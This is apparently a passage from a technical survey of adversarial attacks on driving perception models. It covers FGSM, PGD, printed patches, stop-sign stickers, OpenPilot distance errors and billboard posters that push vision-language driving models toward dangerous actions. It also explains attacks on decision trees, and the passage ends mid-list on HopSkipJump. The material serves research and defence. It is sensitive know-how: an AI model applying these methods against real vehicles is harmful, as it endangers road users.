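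### Commercial sign recognition

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test on cars that people can buy. They drove four recent models from leading brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five combinations of car and sign. For each, the researchers tried three published hiding attacks, computed on two substitute networks, for 30 combinations in all. They drove past each altered sign three times.

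Only two of the 30 combinations worked, but both worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The transfer attacks in the original papers averaged 51.6%. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. The attack with the highest transfer rate in its original paper, 89.8%, failed against all four cars. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported consistently fooling a commercial system in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues' results show that success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

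The researchers also found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove on. The car treated the sign as present until it had passed the place where the sign had been. An attack that makes a false sign appear to such a car therefore has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after a single clear view.

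Wang and colleagues express this difference mathematically. They divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If pᵢ is the attack's success rate in segment i, and the segments are independent, then

hiding success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this model to white-box measurements of the three hiding attacks. The attacks had average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% per frame, but their estimated success rates against a car with memory were only 7%, 45% and 5%.

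An attack that causes sudden braking can follow the same pattern as an appearing attack. In the stereo-camera study, half a second of false depth was enough to trigger sudden braking, even though the readings before and after were correct.

But memory does not fully explain why the attacks failed on the commercial cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' software to look for others. The low test speed of 5 mph (8 km/h) may also have made the sign harder to hide. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, it gets about 13 chances over the last 30 m at that speed, but fewer than three at 25 mph.

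The same formulas show how a comparison between a network and a forest could mislead. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign from a network in half the frames of each of five segments, and from a forest in every frame of four segments and no frame of the fifth. Averaged over all frames, the attack succeeds 50% of the time against the network and 80% against the forest, so the network looks more robust. In a car with memory, however, the attack would hide the sign from the network 3% of the time and never from the forest.

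## How attacks on neural networks work, and what they do to driving models

Most attacks on neural networks reuse a calculation from training. During training, software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. It works out how changing each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

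### The fast gradient sign method

A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the earlier speed-limit example, darkening one corner of the sign lowered p from 0.731 to 0.723, which raised the loss from 0.313 to 0.324.

Let J(x) be the loss on an image x with n pixel values, and let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to value i. If the attacker changes the values by small amounts η₁, …, ηₙ, a linear approximation gives

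J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker can maximise each term separately, by raising value i by the full ε if gᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε if gᵢ is negative. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

where ∇ₓJ(x) is the list of all the slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It needs only one gradient calculation.

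A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 values, and computes the lead of "50" over "80" as a weighted sum of them. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker moves every value by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that hurts "50". The lead falls by

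3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The speed-limit network's scores were 2.0 and 1.0, a lead of 1.0. If that lead came from this linear model, the attack would cut it to 0.04, and a budget of 9/255 would reverse it. Random changes of the same size do far less because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 8/255 typically shifts the lead by only about 0.017.

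Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are built from parts that behave almost linearly. In a linear model, small changes to many inputs add up, so the output can shift further as the number of inputs grows, even if the limit on each change stays the same. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with the same budget.

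*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. A ReLU network is linear only within regions of the input space, and its slope changes from one region to the next. The paper found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does, so the linear approximation is inaccurate over the whole step. FGSM can still work because it uses only the sign of the slope, which has to stay right for enough of the pixels, but an attacker has reason to take smaller steps and recompute the slope after each one.

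### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. It repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ)))

The projection Π brings the image back within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

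PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker may run it from several such points, because the loss has many separate peaks and a single run might stop at a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of about the same height. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and it can't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

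The extra steps lower measured robustness. One of their networks, trained to resist attack, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered object photos, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget. A researcher who tried only FGSM would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

### Patches and printed objects

FGSM and PGD spread faint changes over the whole image. Someone tampering with a real sign can't alter the background, and a camera may not register very faint changes. Physical attacks therefore often use a patch, a small area in which the attacker can change the colours as much as a printer allows. To confine the computed change to the patch, the attacker multiplies it by a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

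A printed pattern also has to work from many distances and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method for this called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one image, the attacker looks for an x′ that maximises an average over viewing conditions t:

average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

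Here t might rotate, shrink or brighten the picture, P is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. A larger λ makes the alteration less visible. At each step the software draws a random batch of viewing conditions, computes the gradient through each, and moves x′ along the average gradient.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle whose shell pattern they had optimised so that a network would classify the turtle as a rifle. In 100 photos from varied viewpoints, the network labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a printed baseball as espresso, the target class, in 59% of photos. Making an attack work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration.

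*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied similar averaging to road signs. The attack used real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, and penalised colours that printers reproduce badly. To place the stickers, the researchers first optimised a change across the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few areas, then recomputed it for those areas alone. Black and white stickers made a network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all lab images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The network received cropped signs, so the test did not measure whether it could find a sign in a scene.

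In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and made-up signs until a sign classifier labelled them as real traffic signs, and reported success rates above 90% in drive-by tests. The printed signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* were made with an extended version of their procedure. These high rates hold for networks the attacker can study, but the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues was one of the three attacks that mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on commercial cars.

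### Steering

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), an early study of attacks on steering, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues assumed an attacker who had broken into a car's electronics and could alter camera images before they reached the network. Using 33,608 road images from a public contest, they trained two convolutional networks to choose between left, straight and right. The smaller network had 25 million weights and was 90% accurate, while the larger had 467 million and was 86% accurate.

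Their attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. For an image x and a target class, it finds the change σ that minimises

‖σ‖₂ + c · f(x + σ)

where f measures how far the target class's score trails the highest other score, and is zero once the target leads. The constant c balances the size of the change against success. Chernikova and colleagues ran this on 300 images with two wrong targets each. For every attack to succeed, the smaller network required an L2 budget of 0.82 and the larger one 121.01.

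The images had 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, so the first figure, an L2 change of 0.82, is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about one brightness step out of 255. The second is large enough that an attacker could erase the road, because turning any image of this size plain grey takes an L2 change of at most about 111. Both figures depend on the hardest of the 600 attacks, and the typical image may have required much less. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that the larger network's complexity made it more robust, but the two networks differ in several other ways, so comparing them is weak evidence for that.

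They also attacked a version of the smaller network that predicted the steering angle itself. The attack multiplied the squared error by at least 20 for 10 of the 100 test images, and by 69 in the worst case, but the median increase was only 2.4-fold. In the example they show, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. No car or simulator acted on these predictions, so the study doesn't establish whether a vehicle would have left its lane.

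### Traffic signs and the choice of network

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) tested the FGSM and PGD attacks on the LISA dataset, a collection of US road signs filmed from a car, in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers to recognise 47 kinds of sign, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. The network classified 84.93% of unaltered test images correctly.

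| Budget (ε) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | not tested | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |

PGD did more damage with a budget of 0.05 than FGSM did with 0.10. Accuracy under PGD stops falling at 0.20, probably because Tadessa and colleagues used ten steps of 0.02, which can move a pixel by at most 0.20 in total. The attack therefore couldn't use the rest of a 0.30 budget. The budgets are also large. If they apply to pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, even 0.05 is more than 12 brightness steps out of 255, so the experiment doesn't measure how fainter changes affect the network.

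A single small network may also be a poor stand-in for neural networks in general. Many studies of sign attacks have reused two networks from the sticker study, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, each named after the dataset it was first trained on. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared these two and a third commonly used network, CNN-STN, with five general-purpose image networks. They trained all eight on both LISA and GTSRB. The networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images, from 99.3% to 99.9% on a 16-class version of LISA and from 96.1% to 99.4% on GTSRB.

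Pavlitska and colleagues then tested each network with two attacks on a stop sign and two on a speed-limit sign. One kind of attack used inconspicuous greyish marks in small areas, and the other could use visible colours. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool. Two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds. The researchers conclude that the customary networks are significantly more susceptible than the general-purpose ones.

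When the inconspicuous attack caused networks to misclassify the LISA stop sign as a "45" sign, GTSRB-CNN gave the wrong label with 80% confidence and CNN-STN with 89%, while the general-purpose ResNet18 and DenseNet gave it with only 31% and 35%. The paper counts this lower confidence as greater resistance, but the label was still wrong, and the visible attack raised the two general-purpose networks' confidence to around 90%. All networks also faced the same attack settings, so some of those that resisted might have failed if Pavlitska and colleagues had tuned the attack to them.

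Size did not explain the differences. GTSRB-CNN was the largest of the eight networks, with 16.5 million weights, while the two that resisted the attacks had 3.5 million or fewer. Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging a network made it more robust to one-step attacks, but they compared different sizes of the same design.

Pavlitska and colleagues also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three standard networks this way. The table shows how often each network predicted the label the attacker chose.

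| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same network design could go from always fooled to almost never fooled when the training data changed. CNN-STN's 0% attack success rate on LISA is also misleading as a sign of robustness. The digital version of the visible attack fooled it with over 99% confidence, but the alteration was apparently too faint to survive printing. The network may also have misread the printed stop sign, because an attack counts as failed if it produces any wrong label other than the intended one.

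Because networks vary this much, the result of a comparison with trees could depend on which network is used. A random forest that withstood attacks better than LISA-CNN might still do worse than MobileNetV2 trained on the same images.

### Distances and stop signs in OpenPilot and YOLO

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai that people use on the road. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the vehicle ahead, and compared the network's estimates with those from the unaltered frames. Their attacks included Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, and CAP-Attack, which carries its patch over from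 one frame to the next.

| Alteration | Average error, 0–20 m away | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 3.92 m | 4.65 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 6.73 m | 6.42 m | 6.83 m |

A positive error means the vehicle ahead appears farther away than it is, which could delay braking. The errors were largest at close range, where a mistake is most dangerous. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the nearby vehicle filling more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. Random noise had little effect, which is consistent with the linear example.

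In their second test, Chen and colleagues set up YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, to find only stop signs. It still found 89% of them under Auto-PGD, but only 61% under FGSM and 63% under random noise. This is puzzling because an attack that takes many steps along the gradient should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single step with the same budget, and both should do more than noise. The paper doesn't state the budgets, so the noise may have been much stronger than the Auto-PGD changes, or Auto-PGD may have been badly tuned. Either way, the 89% is not good evidence that YOLOv8 resists PGD.

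They then tried several defences on the distance estimates, all of which had drawbacks:

- Randomly resizing and padding the image cut the error under Auto-PGD at close range from 34.45 m to 5.04 m. At 60 to 80 m, however, it made vehicles appear about 21 m too close.
- Repairing the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures, cut the close-range error to 4.98 m. It took one to two seconds per image, far too slow for driving.
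- Retraining on a mixture of attacked images, a form of adversarial training, cut it to 5.84 m with no extra delay. On distant vehicles in noisy images, the retrained network's average error was 43 m.

Chen and colleagues do not describe any attack designed to account for the defences. An attacker who knew that the car resized its images at random could average over the possible sizes when designing the attack, as Athalye and colleagues did with rotation and lighting. Such an adaptive attack would probably cause larger errors than the roughly 5 m reported with the defences in place.

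### Do vision-language models resist better?

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which answer in words. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, claim that these models are inherently more robust than networks built for a single task. They fine-tuned six of them to recognise German traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles, and tested each task with a different published attack. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

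| Task and attack | Task-specific networks | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, with a shadow cast on the sign | 39 and 73 | 9 to 16 |
| Steering direction, with a dirty-looking patch on the road | 40 | 0 to 14 |
| Vehicle detection, with camouflage on the vehicle | about 34 | 0 to 7 |

The difference is large and appears in all three tasks. Its significance depends on which model each attack was designed to fool. MohajerAnsari and colleagues never state that they computed the attacks against the vision-language models. The original road patch targeted lane-centring networks, and the camouflage method uses gradients from object detectors such as YOLOv3. The paper calls the attacks "unseen" only in the sense that no model had trained on them.

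If the attacks were designed for other networks, the experiment measured transfer and shows that vision-language models cope well with such attacks. That is useful if attackers have no access to the model or anything like it, but the experiment does not estimate accuracy under attacks designed for these models. The comparison may also have been uneven, because a camouflage pattern made for YOLOv3 is more likely to fool YOLOv5, the task-specific detector in the test, than to fool a model with a very different design.

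An attack's effect seems to depend on the model it targets. In the study that introduced the shadow attack, GTSRB-CNN's accuracy fell to 1.77%. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested the attack on two task-specific sign networks, they were still 56% and 23% accurate, although both are conventional image networks. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise notes that physical attacks on vision modules are hard to transfer directly to vision-language driving systems. Its camouflage, designed for such systems, led several of them to give wrong driving commands.

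Researchers from the same group later designed patches to attack vision-language models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, displayed the patches as posters on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in the CARLA simulator. They had no access to gradients, so in each round they tested small random changes to the poster, along with the opposite changes, and compared the model's answers. They then adjusted the poster towards the versions that brought the answer closer to a dangerous instruction, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. Optimizing one poster took about 6,000 queries.

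The three driving models tested, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the attack, they recommended inappropriate actions in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The failures lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, or three to four seconds at the study's sampling rate. LeapVAD interprets scenes with Qwen-VL, which lost only 13 points on shadowed signs in the 2025 study of six models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because recommending an action is a different task from naming a sign, but they show that a model can cope with attacks designed for other models and still be easy to fool with one designed for it.

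In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) made a separate poster for each of the three models and tried it on the other two. There, the posters kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate, so an attacker may not need to know which vision-language model a car uses. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) studies the same kind of attack. In the poster tests, transfer was stronger between the two models with related image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. If similarity helps attacks transfer, patterns made for lane-centring networks and YOLOv3 would probably do poorly against vision-language models, however vulnerable those models are to attacks designed for them.

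## How attacks on decision trees and forests work

An attacker who has a copy of a decision tree doesn't need a gradient, because the tree's thresholds show how far each feature has to move to reach a different leaf. Finding the smallest change that alters the label is quick for a single tree but can take very long for a forest, because the same change has to move the input to new leaves in enough trees at once. Exact attacks find the smallest change but are slow on large ensembles, while faster attacks may find a larger one.

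### Searching a single tree

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) introduced an attack that uses the structure of the decision tree. The attacker starts at the leaf that the input reaches, goes up to the test just above it, and checks the other branch for a leaf with a different label. If there is none, the attacker goes up another level and checks again. The attacker then changes the features tested on the path to the new leaf so that the input ends up there. The version in ART, a software library for attacking and testing models, changes only the features that would fail a test on that path. By default, it moves each one 0.001 past its threshold.

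A leaf that is close by in the tree may be far away in the input space. The Iris tree from earlier puts a flower with a petal width of 0.9 cm in class 1. The test just above that leaf is at 1.75 cm, and its other branch leads to class 2, so the attack widens the petal by 0.85 cm. Narrowing it by 0.1 cm would have been enough to reach class 0. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't minimise the change, but they found that it altered only a tiny share of the pixels in images of handwritten digits.

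For a single tree, the smallest change that alters the prediction is easy to find. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, so the attacker can measure the distance from the input to every box with a different label and move the input to the closest one. Under the L-infinity norm, that distance is the largest amount by which any feature falls outside the box's range for that feature. A tree with 1,000 leaves requires at most 1,000 of these calculations.

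In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the best small tree for each dataset, exhaustively listed the input changes that would make it wrong, and tested the altered inputs on other trees that were almost as accurate. The more a tree's predictions on ordinary data differed from those of the attacked tree, the more of the altered inputs it tended to get right. The researchers suggest that an organisation could respond to an attack by switching to one of these other trees. An attacker who expected the switch would try to fool several trees with one change, which Hsu and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. Attacking a forest is a similar problem, except that the attacker only has to change the combined result and doesn't have to fool every tree.

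### A forest small enough to attack by hand

Suppose a forest has three trees, each with a single test, and takes two features, x₁ and x₂:

- Tree 1 votes +1 if x₁ is below 0.50.
- Tree 2 votes +1 if x₂ is below 0.60.
- Tree 3 votes +1 if x₁ is below 0.58.

Each tree votes +1 or −1, and the sign of the total decides the label. All three trees vote +1 on the input (0.47, 0.40), for a score of +3, so an attacker has to flip at least two votes to change the label.

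The thresholds divide the input space into six boxes. The table gives the L-infinity distance from the input to each.

| x₁ | x₂ | Votes of trees 1, 2, 3 | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | below 0.60 | +1, +1, +1 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.58 | below 0.60 | −1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0.03 |
| 0.58 or more | below 0.60 | −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 0.11 |
| below 0.50 | 0.60 or more | +1, −1, +1 | +1 | 0.20 |
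| 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.60 or more | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.58 or more | 0.60 or more | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 0.20 |

The smallest successful attack raises x₁ to 0.58, which flips trees 1 and 3, so the minimal adversarial distance is 0.11. Flipping trees 1 and 2 instead requires raising x₁ by 0.03 and x₂ by 0.20, a distance of 0.20. An attacker who considered only the nearest threshold would raise x₁ to 0.50, which flips tree 1 but does not change the label.

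Listing every box is impossible for a large ensemble, since 100 features with only one threshold each already give 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. But when every tree has a single test, there is a shortcut, which Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, used for the L-infinity norm. That norm lets each feature move by up to ε no matter what the others do. The attacker can therefore find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results:

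lowest score = worst total from trees that test x₁ + worst total from trees that test x₂ + …

With a budget of 0.10, x₁ can rise to 0.57, where the votes of trees 1 and 3 cancel out. x₂ can rise to 0.50, where tree 2 still votes +1. The lowest possible score is therefore +1, so no attack within this budget works. With a budget of 0.11, trees 1 and 3 can together contribute −2, which lowers the minimum score to −1, so an attack can succeed. For T one-test trees, the calculation takes time proportional to T log T, mainly to sort the thresholds.

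The shortcut depends on the norm. Under L2, all features share one budget, so the attacker must choose which thresholds to cross. This resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses this resemblance to prove that the exact calculation is NP-complete for L2 and similar norms, even when every tree has only one test.

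### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even determining whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a method that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. No such method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

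Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. The construction works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means true.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another.
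3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For the example clause, this is the path on which A is false, B is true and C is false.
4. With m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m. All other leaves have the value +1.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, each of the m trees adds 1, so the score is m. If it breaks a clause, the tree for that clause adds −m and the other m − 1 trees add at most 1 each, so the score is at most −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. An algorithm that could always find such inputs quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

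The trees in this proof need three levels of tests, because a single-test tree can't represent a clause with three variables. Restricting the trees in other ways doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows that checking robustness under L0, L1 or L2 is still NP-hard for a class of ensembles whose structure makes them easier to analyse.

NP-completeness gives little protection in practice because it concerns worst-case ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles produced by ordinary training might still be easy to attack. An attacker also usually has examples from both classes, so finding some input with the other label is trivial. Finding the closest one is hard, but an attacker who only needs a change within the budget may not need the closest. Andriushchenko and Hein note that computing the smallest adversarial change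 is also NP-hard for neural networks, so the result does not set trees apart from them.

### The exact attack

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the smallest change by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve it.

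The program has one variable p for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. For the forest of three trees, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for the tests in trees 1, 2 and 3. Not every combination is possible, because a value of x₁ below 0.50 is also below 0.58. A consistency constraint rules out the contradictory cases:

p₁ ≤ p₃

Each tree's vote is 2p − 1, so the total is negative only if

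p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1

This is the mislabel constraint. The distance also has to be a linear expression in the test variables. The feature x₁ doesn't have to move if it stays below 0.50, has to move 0.03 to lie between the two thresholds, and has to move 0.11 to get past both. For x₂ the cost is 0 or 0.20. This gives

cost of x₁ = 0.11 − 0.03p₁ − 0.08p₃

cost of x₂ = 0.20 − 0.20p₂

For the L-infinity norm, the program adds a variable b that must be at least as large as the distance each feature moves, and minimises b. The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, p₃ = 0 and b = 0.11, as in the table. For L2, it minimises the sum of the squared distances, which is still linear in p because the program can square each possible distance in advance.

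Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches it. Take a tree with a test p₀ at the top, a test p₁ on the side where p₀ passes and a test p₂ on the side where it fails. If its leaves from left to right are l₁ to l₄, the constraints are

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p₀

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄

The top line allows exactly one leaf per tree, and the other lines require the tests on that leaf's path to have the results that lead to it. For instance, if l₁ is 1, then p₀ and p₁ must both be 1. The mislabel constraint multiplies each leaf variable by the leaf's value and requires the sum over all trees to have the wrong sign.

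A solver typically fixes some tests as passed or failed and calculates the lowest distance still possible. If that distance is no lower than that of the best attack found so far, the solver discards all combinations with those fixed results at once. This can save a lot of time, but is not guaranteed to.

Extra constraints can keep the attack realistic. Suppose a crash-risk model stores the weather as separate 0-or-1 features for clear, rain, snow and fog. Without a constraint, the smallest change might produce a record with both clear weather and snow. One added equation can require exactly one of the four features to be 1. A forest that classifies signs from HOG features is harder to handle, because HOG's rescaling step is not linear. Kantchelian and colleagues left feature extraction out of their experiments and attacked the features directly.

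### Faster attacks that use the trees' structure

For large ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues offer a quicker attack that aims to minimize the number of features changed (the L0 norm). At each step, it makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction, and it stops when the label changes. They developed a method called symbolic prediction to avoid the slow process of rerunning the whole ensemble for every possible change.

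Symbolic prediction sends the original input down each tree with permission to change one feature. At a test that the input would normally fail, the method also follows the other branch, and records which feature would have to change and to what range of values. It abandons a branch once reaching it would take changes to two features. At each leaf, it records the difference from the tree's original output. In the three-tree example, this produces:

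- tree 1: x₁ at 0.50 or more changes the score by −2
- tree 2: x₂ at 0.60 or more changes the score by −2
- tree 3: x₁ at 0.58 or more changes the score by −2

Combining the lists shows that raising x₁ to 0.58 lowers the score by 4, which is enough. The method visits each node of each tree at most once per step. It was fast enough for Kantchelian and colleagues to generate more than 11 million altered examples for training a more robust model. But because it picks the best single change at each step, it can miss a pair of changes that work only together.

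*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a different attack that works for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It represents each input by a leaf tuple, which lists the leaf the input reaches in each tree. All inputs with the same tuple lie in one box and get the same score, so the attack can move from box to box instead of taking small steps within a box that don't change the score.

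The attack starts from an input that the model gets wrong. It then looks at tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, discards any that no real input could produce or that restore the correct label, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It repeats this until no neighbouring tuple is closer. To save time, it considers only the trees whose thresholds keep the current point from moving closer to the original. On a digit task with 784 features and 400 trees, it checked about 368 neighbours per step and took about 159 steps.

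The distance an attack finds can depend on its starting point. In the three-tree example, an attack that starts at (0.70, 0.70) is in the box where all three trees vote −1, and the nearest point in that box is 0.20 from the original input. Switching tree 2 back to +1 keeps the label wrong and cuts the distance to 0.11, the true minimum. An attack that starts at (0.55, 0.70) is in the box where only tree 3 votes +1, which is also 0.20 from the input. Switching tree 1 or tree 2 restores the correct label, and switching tree 3 brings the point no closer, so the search stops at 0.20, almost double the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using 20 random starting points and making random jumps when the search gets stuck.

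### Attacks that only query the model

All the methods so far are white-box attacks. Decision-based attacks need only the model's labels.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, used the model's labels to measure g(θ), the distance an input must move in direction θ before its label first changes. A tree ensemble's output jumps from one label to another, but g(θ) usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. The attacker can measure g(θ) by moving outwards from the original input in steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. To search for the direction with the smallest g(θ), the attacker tries small random changes of direction to see which ones shorten the distance.

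They tested this on gradient-boosted trees trained with LightGBM, another common implementation. The trees were 98.09% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table shows the average L2 distance of the adversarial examples, along with results for HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions.

| Approximate queries per input | MNIST | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 0.611 | 0.346 |
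| 11,000 to 12,000 | 0.558 | 0.218 |
| 30,000 to 32,000 | 0.551 | 0.170 |

On HIGGS, the distance from the original input to the adversarial example halved as the number of queries rose from 4,000 to the largest number tested, and it was still falling. Stopping at 4,000 queries would have made those trees look twice as robust as they did at the largest number.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, also needs only labels. It repeats three steps:

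1. Starting from a misclassified input, it searches along the straight line towards the original until it is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. It tries many small random moves u around that point and averages them, counting a move as +u if the label is wrong and −u if it is right. The average points roughly towards the region where the model is wrong.
3. It takes a step in that direction, halving the step if necessary to keep the label wrong, and returns to the line search.

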